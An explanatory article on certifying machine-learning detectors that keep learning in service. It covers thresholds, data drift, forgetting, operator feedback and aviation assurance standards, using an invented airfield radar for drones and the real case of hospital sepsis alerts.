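# Certifying adaptive detection systems: what engineers need to see inside a model that keeps learning

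## Adaptive detectors and the engineers who approve them

An adaptive detector decides whether something is present, such as a drone near a runway, a tumour in a scan or a hand too close to a saw blade, and its decisions can change with the data it receives in service. Most adaptive detectors contain a machine-learning model, which is a mathematical function with internal numbers called parameters. Programmers write a training procedure that sets the parameters using many examples, instead of choosing them by hand.

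A detector whose mistakes could hurt someone usually needs approval before anyone may rely on it. Certifying engineers handle this approval. The term covers both the developer's engineers, who assemble the evidence, and the authority's engineers, who judge it. Their evidence applies to the parameters the model had when they tested it. If the parameters keep changing, the operators (the people who act on the detector's output in their work) may no longer be using the detector that the engineers approved.

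### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector turns each incoming signal into a score and reports a target only if the score is above a threshold. There are four possible outcomes. Reporting a target that is there is a hit, and reporting one that isn't is a false alarm. Reporting nothing is a miss if a target was there and a correct rejection if none was. Psychologists who study human attention use the same names as engineers, as in the short primer in *Beyond detection rate*.

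Two rates summarize a detector's performance: the detection rate, which is the share of real targets that score above the threshold, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of non-targets that do. People often mistake the false alarm rate for the share of alarms that are false, which can be far higher. When non-targets vastly outnumber targets, a third of all alarms can be false even with a false alarm rate of 1%.

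The two rates hang together through the threshold. Write F₀ for the cumulative distribution of scores when no target is present (the probability that a score falls at or below a given value) and F₁ for the same thing when a target is present. *Target Detection with Tightly-coupled Wideband Antenna Arrays* (2026) gives the general recipe. The designer chooses a tolerable false alarm rate P_FA, and the threshold t follows:

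t = F₀⁻¹(1 − P_FA)

For a false alarm rate of 1%, t is the score that 99% of non-targets stay below. The detection rate then follows as well, with nothing left to choose:

P_D = 1 − F₁(t)

Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and lowering it does the opposite, so moving the threshold alone can't produce more detections and fewer false alarms. That requires a score that better separates targets from non-targets, which takes a better sensor, better signal processing or a model with different parameters.

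The recipe assumes that engineers know F₀ and F₁. In practice they estimate both from recordings, which may not match the site. In *Integrated Sensing and Communications*, a tutorial on radar and radio, Ekin (2026) points out that clutter, meaning unwanted reflections from the surroundings, can dominate the receiver's noise. Radar engineers have long dealt with this by using a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, which recomputes its threshold from the echo energy around each point it examines. They call this threshold adaptive, and it does change with the data, but it follows a formula that an engineer can read and check in advance. In the glossary of its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly distinguishes a system that adjusts itself to maintain its performance from one that learns during operations.

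### Frozen, replaced or still learning

A frozen model's learned parameters do not change after approval. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual routine from the US Navy's perspective, in which developers train a model on one dataset, test it on held-out data, save it and stop training. EASA calls this offline learning.

An offline update repeats that routine for each new version. The developer collects new data, trains a new version away from operations and installs it as a separate step. The model is frozen between installations. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts this pattern in principle in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), provided that each new version goes through safety assurance before it flies. The developer can therefore update the model only as often as it can produce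 the evidence.

In online learning, a detector's parameters change during operation in response to the data it receives. The FAA calls such systems "learning AI", as opposed to "learned AI", partly because readers might take "online" to mean "connected to the internet". It notes that nobody can qualify each version of such a system, so any assurance has to cover the learning itself. For now, it treats this as a research topic.

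A small experiment by Goodman and colleagues shows why continued learning is attractive. They trained a network to read handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 10 degrees. It made no mistakes on digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but at 90 to 120 degrees its accuracy was 22%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. A frozen model cannot recover from such a change. But learning in service is also hazardous, because the incoming data have no labels. An airfield radar, for example, records tracks without any confirmation of which ones were drones. The system has to group new examples with old ones by resemblance, and if it groups them wrongly, it trains on its own mistakes.

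Some designs fall between offline and online updates. The Navy prototype keeps a reserved set of parameters alongside an active set that continues to train. The active set replaces the reserved one only if it meets the safety and performance standards and offers an improvement. A human supervisor must also agree, unless the designers turn that requirement off. This looks much like a very fast offline update when a supervisor is involved, but otherwise it is online learning with automatic checks. The certification question for any design is whether a person judges evidence about a particular set of parameters before anyone depends on it.

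### Why certification needs the configuration to stay put

Certification is a judgement, based on evidence, that a defined configuration meets its requirements. The configuration is the exact combination of hardware, software, settings and, for a machine-learning system, parameters. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) quotes a standard definition in which a third party gives written assurance of conformity to specified requirements.

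In rough outline, engineers certify a system by testing a configuration under stated conditions, finding that it meets a requirement, and concluding that the system in service will meet it too. For the conclusion to hold, the service conditions have to resemble the test conditions, and the system in service has to be the one they tested. Engineers therefore define an operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the model's performance has been shown. To make sure the system is the same, they use configuration control, which EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, lists among the ordinary parts of AI assurance. For conventional software or a frozen model, this check is almost trivial because engineers can compare the installed file with the approved one. Online learning changes the model by design, so the comparison fails even without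 a fault or misconduct. The test report remains true of the approved version, but someone has to argue separately that any of its findings apply to the updated model.

Repeat tests are also less informative when a detector learns in service, because the model may have changed between tests. EASA defines a deterministic system as one that produces identical outputs from identical inputs, and a frozen network normally meets that definition. A detector that keeps learning may classify a track as a bird on Monday and an identical track as a drone on Friday. It then meets the definition only if everything it received in between counts as part of the input.

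Engineers certify modified software all the time, but with machine learning they can no longer confine the re-examination to the part that changed. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and an engineer can trace each one to the requirement it serves. Tambon and colleagues describe the change as a shift from deduction to induction: the rules now come from training data, so the specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. The FAA raises a related problem with its own methods, which assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design. An engineer cannot trace each of the thousands of weights in a neural network to a requirement, so when some weights change, no document shows which requirement to re-examine.

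After reviewing 217 papers from 2015 to 2020, Tambon and colleagues concluded that no certification method in the strict sense yet existed for machine-learning software. Regulators have since been building one. EASA's central idea is learning assurance, meaning planned actions that give confidence that errors in a data-driven learning process were found and corrected. This definition best fits a learning process that has finished. EASA is still revising its guidance. In June, EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper for comment, adding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more highly automated systems to the scope.

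### Who needs an explanation

EASA names four groups with a reason to ask how a model produces its results: those who develop it, those who approve it, those who work with it, and those who later examine what it did, such as accident investigators and maintenance staff.

Developers want to find where the model fails, which biases it has learned from its data and in which regions of the input it performs badly. The authority's engineers want mostly the same information to support a decision they will have to defend. Investigators want to reconstruct one event, perhaps months later, so for an adaptive detector they need the parameters as they were at that minute. All three groups can use a lot of technical detail and have time to read it. Operators need to anticipate what the detector will do and understand the alarm in front of them, in terms that fit their work and while there is still time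 to act. EASA notes that details of a model's inner workings could be useful to a developer but meaningless to an end user.

Writers often use three terms interchangeably for what these engineers want. Transparency is the broadest: the degree to which people can find out how a system produces its outputs by any means, including training records, change logs, test results and access to the code. Interpretability is narrower and concerns the trained model, and an interpretability tool is a method that describes how such a model reaches its outputs. Explainability concerns the person who receives the information. EASA defines it as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and at a suitable time.

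A log entry showing that a detector's parameters changed at 3 a.m. makes the system more transparent but doesn't explain the model. A diagram of which internal units respond to propeller echoes is interpretability work, but it doesn't help a controller who has twenty seconds to decide whether to stop a landing. A message on the controller's screen reading "drone: propeller signature" might be just what the controller needs. But it might come from a separate routine that has little to do with what the model computed, which would make it unreliable, however clear it is. Official usage is looser. EASA's 2026 conference paper puts transparency and explainability under one heading, as the information that users, organisations and authorities need about a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs.

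### An invented airfield radar

Airports have reason to want radar that can tell drones from birds, because both are hazards to aircraft but call for different responses. EASA describes bird radars that track flocks and single birds out to 10 kilometres, but says that no single technology yet detects drones well enough alone. Drones and birds look alike on radar. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) notes that both fly low and slowly and have a small radar cross-section, which is a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar. According to *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024), their speeds and flight paths can also be nearly identical, which may cause many false alarms. The most useful difference is the micro-Doppler signature. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements*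 (2026) explains that a drone's spinning propellers modulate the frequency of the echo, producing a pattern that identifies it. The radar needs fine enough frequency resolution to detect this pattern.

In a hypothetical case, an airfield installs a radar classifier whose test set holds 10,000 recorded tracks. Of these, 9,800 are birds and 200 are drones, of which 160 are large and 40 are small and slow. Certifying engineers approve this classifier, version A, based on the test. It then learns online for three months from whatever flies past and becomes version B. The engineers run version B on the same tracks.

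| Invented test results | Version A (approved) | Version B (three months later) |
|---|---|---|
| Large drones detected, of 160 | 152 (95%) | 160 (100%) |
| Small, slow drones detected, of 40 | 38 (95%) | 32 (80%) |
| All drones detected, of 200 | 190 (95%) | 192 (96%) |
| False alarms, of 9,800 birds | 98 (1.0%) | 49 (0.5%) |

Version B's headline figures are better, with a higher detection rate and half the false alarms. Moving the threshold could not have improved both, so the scores themselves must have changed. No one would see a warning in the overall accuracy either. It rises from 98.9% to 99.4%, on a test where a classifier that never reported a drone would score 98%. On this mix of tracks, the share of alarms that are false falls from 34% to 20%, which operators would probably welcome.

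Version A missed 2 of the 40 small drones and version B missed 8. The overall rate does not show this because it is an average weighted by the share of each size in the test set, where 80% of the drones are large and 20% are small. Version B's overall rate is therefore 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 80% = 96%. Its five-point gain on large drones outweighs its fifteen-point loss on small ones.

*Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) compared a neural network with a classical CFAR detector on a deliberately hard test, at a target false alarm rate of one in a thousand. The network performed worse when trained on a basic training set. Adding more kinds of training examples made it clearly better overall, but the classical detector still found more of the faint echoes.

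Both versions of the invented radar would meet a requirement to "detect at least 95% of drones, with a false alarm rate of at most 1%", and version B would meet it by a wider margin. If the requirement were 95% for each size of drone, version A would pass and version B would fail. The engineers in the example can find this difference because they have labelled tracks, a record of drone size and a copy of version B to test. An engineer at the airfield would see only that the radar raises fewer alarms than it did three months ago, and the certificate would still describe version A.

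## How a detector changes in service and what its operators need to know

Alarms at an airfield may drop because the threshold moved, the traffic changed, or the model has new parameters. Engineers can work out some of these changes on paper before installation, but they can discover others only afterwards.

### A threshold that follows a known rule

A cell-averaging CFAR detector works on echoes that the radar has sorted into cells, each covering a short stretch of distance. To judge one cell, the detector takes the mean power of N neighbouring cells and multiplies it by a fixed factor α:

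T = α × (mean power of the N neighbouring cells)

The detector reports a target if the cell's own power is above T. Designers leave the adjacent cells out of the average because a large target's power can spill into them.

The factor α follows from the false alarm rate that the designer will tolerate. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, treats the noise power in each cell as independent and exponentially distributed, so that it exceeds x times its average with probability e^(−x). If the detector knew the average noise exactly, a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would need a threshold of 9.2 times the noise. But it has only an estimate from N cells, which is sometimes too low. Allowing for that gives

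P_FA = (1 + α/N)^(−N)

and therefore

α = N(P_FA^(−1/N) − 1)

For N = 16 and P_FA = 10⁻⁴, the term P_FA^(−1/N) is 10^0.25, or about 1.778, so α is 16 × 0.778, or about 12.45. This is higher than 9.2 because the noise is estimated from only 16 cells. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) applies the same formula with 56 cells. The formula does not include the noise level, so if rain doubles the power in every cell, the threshold doubles too and the false alarm rate stays at 1 in 10,000.

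The rule can miss a drone when a neighbouring cell contains a strong echo, and an engineer can calculate this effect too. Suppose that 15 of the 16 neighbouring cells are at the ordinary noise level and the other contains another aircraft, whose echo is 20 times that level. The mean is then (15 + 20)/16 = 2.19, which raises the threshold from 12.45 to about 27.2 times the noise. A drone whose echo is 20 times the noise would exceed the first threshold but not the second, so two such drones flying a few cells apart would hide each other.

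Weinberg simulated this with 32 cells and found that strong interference seriously reduced detection. It reduced detection less in a variant that ranks the neighbouring cells and uses one near the top of the ranking instead of the average. Weinberg also found that at the edge of a patch of strong clutter, the false alarm rate first falls below its design value, then jumps above it once the tested cell is inside the patch. The exponential assumption can also fail, as it does for sea clutter seen by a high-resolution radar.

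A CFAR detector can be wrong, but anyone with a recording of the neighbouring cells can recompute the threshold and see why it failed to report a drone.

### Drift around a frozen model

A frozen model's error rates can still change, because those rates also depend on operating conditions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, distinguishes three kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs change. At an airfield, a new hangar might add reflections absent from the training recordings. In concept drift, the relation between the input and the right answer changes, as it would if a new drone had an echo like a gull's. In label drift, the mix of right answers changes, for instance when the autumn migration brings ten times as many birds.

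All three can happen together, and the true labels are often missing while the system is running. Engineers then watch the inputs and outputs instead, using drift monitors covered in a later section. A drift alarm doesn't identify the cause, though. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) points out that an alarm shows only an apparent difference between stretches of data, given how someone divided them, and that checking whether the underlying concept changed is often infeasible.

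### The sepsis alerts of 2020

The best-known case is a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched the alerts off because nurses said there were too many.

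*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares a sepsis model's daily alerts before and after COVID-19 reached the hospitals. Three weeks before the hospitals' first cases, the model raised 953 alerts a day among 10,159 patients. Three weeks after, it raised 1,363 a day among 6,634 patients. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the share of patients with an alert went from 9% to 21%.

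Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, called the Michigan alerts spurious. They said the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would make this a case of concept drift. Wong and colleagues were more guarded. They did not measure accuracy, and they noted that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker group of patients on the wards. Karandeep Singh of Michigan co-wrote both publications, despite this difference.

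Their counts allow a rough check on that explanation. Even if none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later figure would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%, well short of 21%. The other alerts must have come from sicker patients or from the model flagging patients wrongly, and the counts don't show which. A nurse needed to know, because sicker patients call for more staff at the bedside, while a model that flags patients wrongly calls for switching the alerts off.

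Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found it better than the original at all four health systems they studied. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and between 29 and 37 at the others. At those thresholds, a patient scoring 20 would trigger an alert only at the first system, so a nurse who changes jobs may have to learn the detector again. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

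### How fielded detectors decay

More recent studies follow models for years, though their headline figures should be interpreted with care. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 with the original coefficients and treated the top tenth as high risk. The share of high-risk patients who went on to be admitted or die fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which they estimated meant 18,288 additional false positives.

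Most of that fall can be explained without any fault in the model, because it always flags a tenth of patients and the outcome became rarer, dropping from 3.8% to 3.0%. The share of true cases that it flagged hardly changed, and works out at 48.4% in the first year and 47.8% in the last. If that share had stayed at 48.4%, the share of correct flags would still have dropped to about 14.4%. This also fits Kolla and colleagues' finding that the decline was no smaller when they retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most. They found no significant decline between 2016 and 2018.

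*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors over four successive periods. The F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 for a model that was not retrained. The steepest drop came as fraud declined from 3.49% to 3.13% of cases. That decline alone would make correct alarms only about a tenth rarer, so the model itself probably caused some of the loss.

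Average performance can also hide differences in how well a detector recognises each class over time. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, trained a classifier to recognise 21 kinds of smart-home device from their network traffic. They froze it at the end of 2021 and tested it every week for two years in a laboratory. Its performance began to fall in mid-2022 and partly recovered in late 2023, although the model had not changed. It continued to recognise six kinds of device about as well as before but got worse at eleven. Someone who tested it only in early 2022 and late 2023 would have missed the period when it performed worst.

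Decay can be faster when the targets have a reason to avoid detection. Some malware generates new domain names to contact its controllers, and its developers keep changing the method to get past filters. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) trained three types of detector on one year's domain names at a time, from 2017 to 2025, and tested each on every later year. As the detectors aged, the share of malicious names they missed rose sharply. Even detectors trained on 2023 data, which started well, deteriorated within a year or two.

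Retraining helps, but how long the benefit lasts depends on what caused the decline. Lee and colleagues call the benefit of yearly retraining short-lived. Their retrained fraud detectors had F1 scores 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the detector left unchanged, but the retrained detectors' scores also declined. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a model trained on 2015 data from an industrial testbed raised three or four false alarms an hour on data from 2017. Recalibrating it on the newer data did not fix this. The paper takes this as indirect evidence that the testbed's configuration had changed, and considers retraining the most reliable remedy. A CFAR-style adjustment, then, can correct for a noisier background but not for a change in what the signals mean.

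*High Time for Pathology AI* calls degradation a risk but not inevitable. It cites an earlier study by Vela and colleagues, who found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against reading that figure as the share of pathology AI tools that will degrade.

### When the parameters change too

Online learning adds a second moving part. A common method is gradient descent, in which each new example nudges the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error on that example:

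new parameters = old parameters − η × (slope of the error on the latest example)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. This rule is as explicit as the CFAR formula, but engineers have no comparable formula for the result. A CFAR threshold depends on 16 cells measured at that moment, whereas the parameters of version B of the invented radar depend on every track it learned from over three months, and on their order. No one can write down version B's false alarm rate in advance, the way Weinberg does for the cell-averaging detector.

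The rule also does nothing to protect what the model has already learned. Each step reduces the error on recent examples. If small drones are rare that season, few steps pull the parameters back towards recognising them, and the model can lose that skill while it improves on everything else. Researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that this is why developers leave today's large language models largely static. They warn that a model that kept learning could accidentally lose its safety training in the same way.

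Goodman and colleagues included a stored test set in the US Navy prototype so that a monitor could look for forgetting. They also ran simulations with rotated digits. When the digits turned slowly, retraining in service kept accuracy well above that of a system that did not retrain, but when they turned quickly, it made no significant difference. Without labels for live data, the system relied on substitutes for accuracy, such as its own confidence. Confidence and accuracy were correlated in those trials, but a model that has learned to classify small drones as birds may well do so with high confidence.

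### Dismissed alarms as labels

At the hypothetical airfield, the labels came from the operators. Whenever an operator dismissed an alarm on a slow track, the system stored the track with the label "bird" and trained on it.

Operators dismiss alarms for many reasons besides the absence of a drone. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on the safety of AI in healthcare, notes that people accept fewer alerts as they are repeated. Some feedback is accidental. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how staff at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, noticed a sudden jump in responses to an algorithm that measures body composition. A new user had been clicking on its results by mistake while looking for those of a different algorithm. The staff explained the interface and improved their training material. A system that learned from clicks would have trained on those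 mistakes.

Suppose 10,000 slow tracks pass the airfield, 100 of them are drones, and version A's overall rates of 95% detection and 1% false alarms hold for slow tracks. Version A raises 194 alarms, 95 for drones and 99 for birds. About half the alarms are false, so operators get used to dismissing alarms. If they dismiss all 99 birds and one in five of the 95 drones, the system gains 118 "bird" labels, of which 19 are wrong. Those 19 are probably the drones that look most like birds, and wrong labels do the most harm there.

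The other 5 drones never raised an alarm, so operators had nothing to confirm or dismiss, and the system learned nothing from them. Feedback on alarms can correct false alarms but not missed drones. As the model becomes less sensitive to slow drones, fewer of them raise alarms, and operators get fewer chances to correct the model.

Azizi and colleagues found a related problem when choosing which data to label for retraining. Using only the examples that a drift detector picked missed parts of the new behaviour, and a uniform random sample worked better. At the airfield, the equivalent would be to have someone identify a random selection of tracks, including silent ones.

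An attacker can exploit the same weakness through data poisoning, which means adding misleading examples to the data from which a model learns. A detector that learns in service takes some of its training data from the outside world, so the attacker may not need access to the software. The malware writers in Lee and colleagues' study changed their own behaviour instead of tampering with the detectors. To the airfield's operators, either approach would look much like the innocent mislabelling above, with alarms on one kind of target gradually becoming rarer. The remedies differ, because retraining on contaminated data teaches the model the same error again.

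### The meaning of silence

Operators see alarms, but they rely just as much on silence, because most tracks raise no alarm and the controller lets aircraft land. How safe that is depends on the chance that a silent track is a drone:

P(drone | silent) = missed drones ÷ all silent tracks

For version A, with 1 drone per 100 slow tracks, this is

(0.01 × 0.05) ÷ (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 1 in 1,960

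For version B, which detects 80% of the small, slow drones and has a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it is

(0.01 × 0.20) ÷ (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 1 in 490

A slow track that raises no alarm is now four times as likely to be one the detector should have flagged, but everything the operators can see has improved. Alarms per 10,000 slow tracks have fallen from 194 to about 130, and the share of alarms that are real has risen from 49% to 62%.

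A fall to 130 alarms could also have a harmless cause. If version A were still running and only 32 of the 10,000 tracks were drones, it would also raise about 130 alarms. It would miss 1 or 2 drones instead of 20, and about 1 in 6,200 silent tracks would be a drone. The same number of alarms can therefore occur in two situations where the risk that a silent track is a drone differs more than twelvefold. Checking the alarms would help to tell the two apart, since only 23% would be real in the harmless case. But this requires someone to find out what each alarm was, and a tired operator who is dismissing alarms does not do that.

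Sometimes a detector reports nothing because it is not working at all. Cook and colleagues report that weekly runs of two of the Mayo Clinic's 17 algorithms dropped to zero. In one case, someone had changed the text description attached to a type of scan, and the software that distributes images no longer recognised it. In the other, a change in the technical architecture had disconnected the algorithm. Neither model had changed. Staff noticed because they were counting runs as well as findings.

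Each explanation for a quiet radar calls for a different response.

| Why alarms on slow tracks fell | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer drones are flying | Carrying on as before | Lowering the threshold, which would add false alarms |
| Data are not reaching the detector | Repairing the feed and keeping watch by other means | Retraining the model |
| New drones resemble birds | Collecting and labelling new tracks, then retraining | Restoring version A, which has never met them either |
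| The model learned from wrong labels | Restoring version A and correcting the labels | Waiting for it to learn its way out |
| Someone contaminated the data | Restoring version A, isolating the recent data and investigating | Retraining on the recent data |

An operator can't be expected to make this diagnosis from the screen. Engineers with time and access can use the methods described in a later section to locate a change inside the model, but the operator is often the first to notice that something has changed and has to act before the engineers finish. Finlayson and colleagues divide the work similarly. They ask clinicians to report when a model's output stops matching their own judgement, or when something about their patients or practice has changed. Governance teams should make reporting easy and watch for events clinicians may not see, such as a software update that redefines one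 of the model's inputs.

### When a more accurate model makes a worse team

Operators also need to know about changes that improve a detector's average performance. People who work with a detector learn where it is reliable and focus their own effort on the cases where it isn't. An update can make that knowledge out of date.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They hired online workers to sort 150 objects into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI assistant called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. For each object, a worker could accept the advice or spend time computing the correct answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice lost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing. A worker who always accepted would average zero, because 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. To make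 money, workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong, which might be, for example, on every blue square.

After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for some of the workers. One group received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. Another group received an incompatible update, and Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. The compatible update improved workers' results, but workers who received the incompatible one did worse than those whose assistant had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when it failed.

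The payments explain why. A worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. That adds 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, less than the 16 cents a worker loses by wrongly accepting Marvin's answer once. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate work in which mistakes have serious consequences. With a smaller penalty, workers might have earned more with the more accurate assistant despite the confusion.

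They also proposed a measure of how far an update respects what users have learned:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version got right)

Every negative flip, a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, lowers the compatibility score. Ordinary retraining does not take these flips into account. In one test, a model that predicts deaths in hospital was trained first on 200 records and then on 5,000. Its ability to rank patients by risk improved from 0.68 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But its compatibility with the old version was only 40%, which means it was wrong about 60% of the patients the old version had judged correctly.

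Their remedy is to add a second term to the error that training minimises. This term, weighted by λ, counts the new model's error only on cases the old model got right. Raising λ a little made updates noticeably more compatible with almost no loss of accuracy. Pushing compatibility close to 100% reduced accuracy, so a developer has to choose how to balance the two.

A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), adjusts the penalty to each user, since two people may rely on different strengths of the same model. Picking the best variant for each user improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, although results varied widely. The test used groups of records with labels such as "husband" and "own child" in place of real users, so it is evidence about the training method and neither replicates nor challenges the finding about people.

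That finding comes from a simple game, and relearning at an airfield could be faster or slower. Professional operators can be briefed about an update, which should shorten the relearning. But workers in the game saw the result of every decision, so they could find the new weak spots quickly. The airfield's operators get no such feedback on silent tracks, and they could go on trusting version B with small drones for months.

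A short briefing for operators could give the date the model changed, state that the radar now misses about one in five small, slow drones, up from one in twenty, and ask them to check silent, slow tracks near the runway by other means until further notice. But writing it requires first testing version B separately on small drones.

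## What certifying engineers need to see before approval

Certifying engineers have to judge a detector before anyone relies on it, so they can't wait to see which drones it misses in use. For conventional software, their established method traces every line of code to a reason for including it. Much of the guidance on machine learning is meant to replace the parts of that method that don't work for learned models.

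### From requirement to code

Most developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that the US non-profit RTCA published in 2011. Ground systems have a close counterpart, DO-278A. Under DO-178C, the developer assigns the software a level based on what could happen if it failed, from A for a possible catastrophe to E for no effect on safety. The developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A but only 26 at level D.

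Suppose the invented airfield had bought a conventional classifier, with rules written by a programmer. One requirement might be to report a drone if a track shows a propeller pattern and a speed below 30 metres a second. Engineers break this down until each piece corresponds to a few lines of code, and they record the links so that every requirement can be traced to code and every line of code to a requirement. Reviewers check each step against the one before. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do many of these checks.

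Engineers write the tests from the requirements, not the code. They might test a track at 29 metres a second and another at 31. After reading the code, they can reason that it will treat a track at 10 the same way as one at 29, because nothing in it separates the two.

They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran, mainly to find behaviour that isn't in the requirements. At level C, every statement has to run at least once. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself. That takes three tests here: a slow track with the pattern, a fast track with the pattern, and a slow track without it. If a line never runs, the engineers have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the line isn't meant to run in this installation.

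Configuration control ties all this evidence to one exact version of the software. When a programmer changes a line of code, engineers follow the recorded links to the requirements and tests the change affects, and repeat that work.

### Which links fail for a neural network

Now let a neural network do the same job. The requirement at the top can stay, for example to detect at least 95% of drones of each size. The code that runs the network is ordinary code, and there isn't much of it, because in a simple network nearly every unit does the same calculation:

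output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x values are the unit's inputs. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. An engineer can trace this line to a design document, review it and test it. But the weights determine whether a track counts as a drone, and no requirement specifies that w₁ should be 0.0317.

DO-178C has a category, parameter data items, for numbers that developers store apart from the code, and engineers have to verify that each value is correct. They can look up the length of a runway, but a neural network's weights have no reference values to check against. If training had started from different random numbers, every weight would be different and the network might work just as well. A reviewer can therefore confirm that the software multiplies an input by a weight of 0.0317 correctly, but not that 0.0317 is the correct weight.

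Engineers can still test the network against requirements, but they learn less from each test. No line of code guarantees that the network treats a track at 10 metres a second like one at 29, so engineers can't assume that results from the tracks they tested hold for the tracks in between.

Structural coverage loses the most value. The calculation's only decision is whether the sum is above zero. A single radar track that puts some units above zero and others below runs every statement and takes both branches, which satisfies even the level A requirement. The coverage report would still show 100% if someone replaced version A's weights with version B's, and very likely with random weights too.

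*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) calls the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems. That is fair for the model's weights, but the sensor software, the display and the code that runs the network can all still go through that framework. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA makes the narrower claim that a learned model's behaviour may be hard to describe fully by breaking down requirements, and that engineers can't separate this behaviour from the data and learning process behind it.

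### Learning assurance step by step

If engineers can't check the weights one by one, they can at least check how the weights were produced, an approach called learning assurance. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes its steps, which came out of joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight-control software. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down the left side and the matching checks up the right. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

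| Step in the W | What it would involve for the invented radar |
|---|---|
| Requirements management | State the detection rate for each size of drone, and in what conditions |
| Data management | Record and label tracks, then divide them into training, validation and test sets |
| Learning process management | Choose the kinds of network to try, the measures of success and the training set-up |
| Model training | Train candidates and pick the best one on the validation set |
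| Learning process verification | Run the chosen model on the test set and study its failures |
| Model implementation | Convert the model to run on the radar's own processor |
| Inference model verification and integration | Check speed, memory use and accuracy on that processor |
| Independent data and learning verification | Confirm that the team used the right data throughout |
| Requirements verification | Show that the whole radar meets the requirements |

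The conversion step has no close equivalent in ordinary programming. A small processor may round the model's weights, so a track that scored just above the threshold on the developer's computer may score just below it at the airfield. Engineers therefore have to show that the conversion preserved the model's accuracy.

The test set also needs protection. Cima and colleagues warn that developers who evaluate several models on the same test set must control this reuse carefully, or they lose the guarantee the test was meant to give. This is harder with an adaptive detector. If the engineers check a new version every week against the same 10,000 tracks and keep whichever does best, they gradually fit the detector to those tracks.

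EASA wants developers to set requirements for the data as carefully as for the system. They should be able to say where each item came from, who labelled it and how, how accurate it is and whether anything could have corrupted it. They also need to show that the data will still apply while the detector is in use, and that the training, validation and test sets are independent of one another. Version B's labels could hardly meet a requirement on labelling, because they came from alarms that operators dismissed only to clear a screen.

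The data must also be representative and complete, two requirements that are easy to confuse. Data are representative if they have roughly the same mix as the traffic in service, and complete if they cover the whole operational design domain. A year of ordinary recordings might be representative but still incomplete, for example if none of them captured a small drone in heavy rain.

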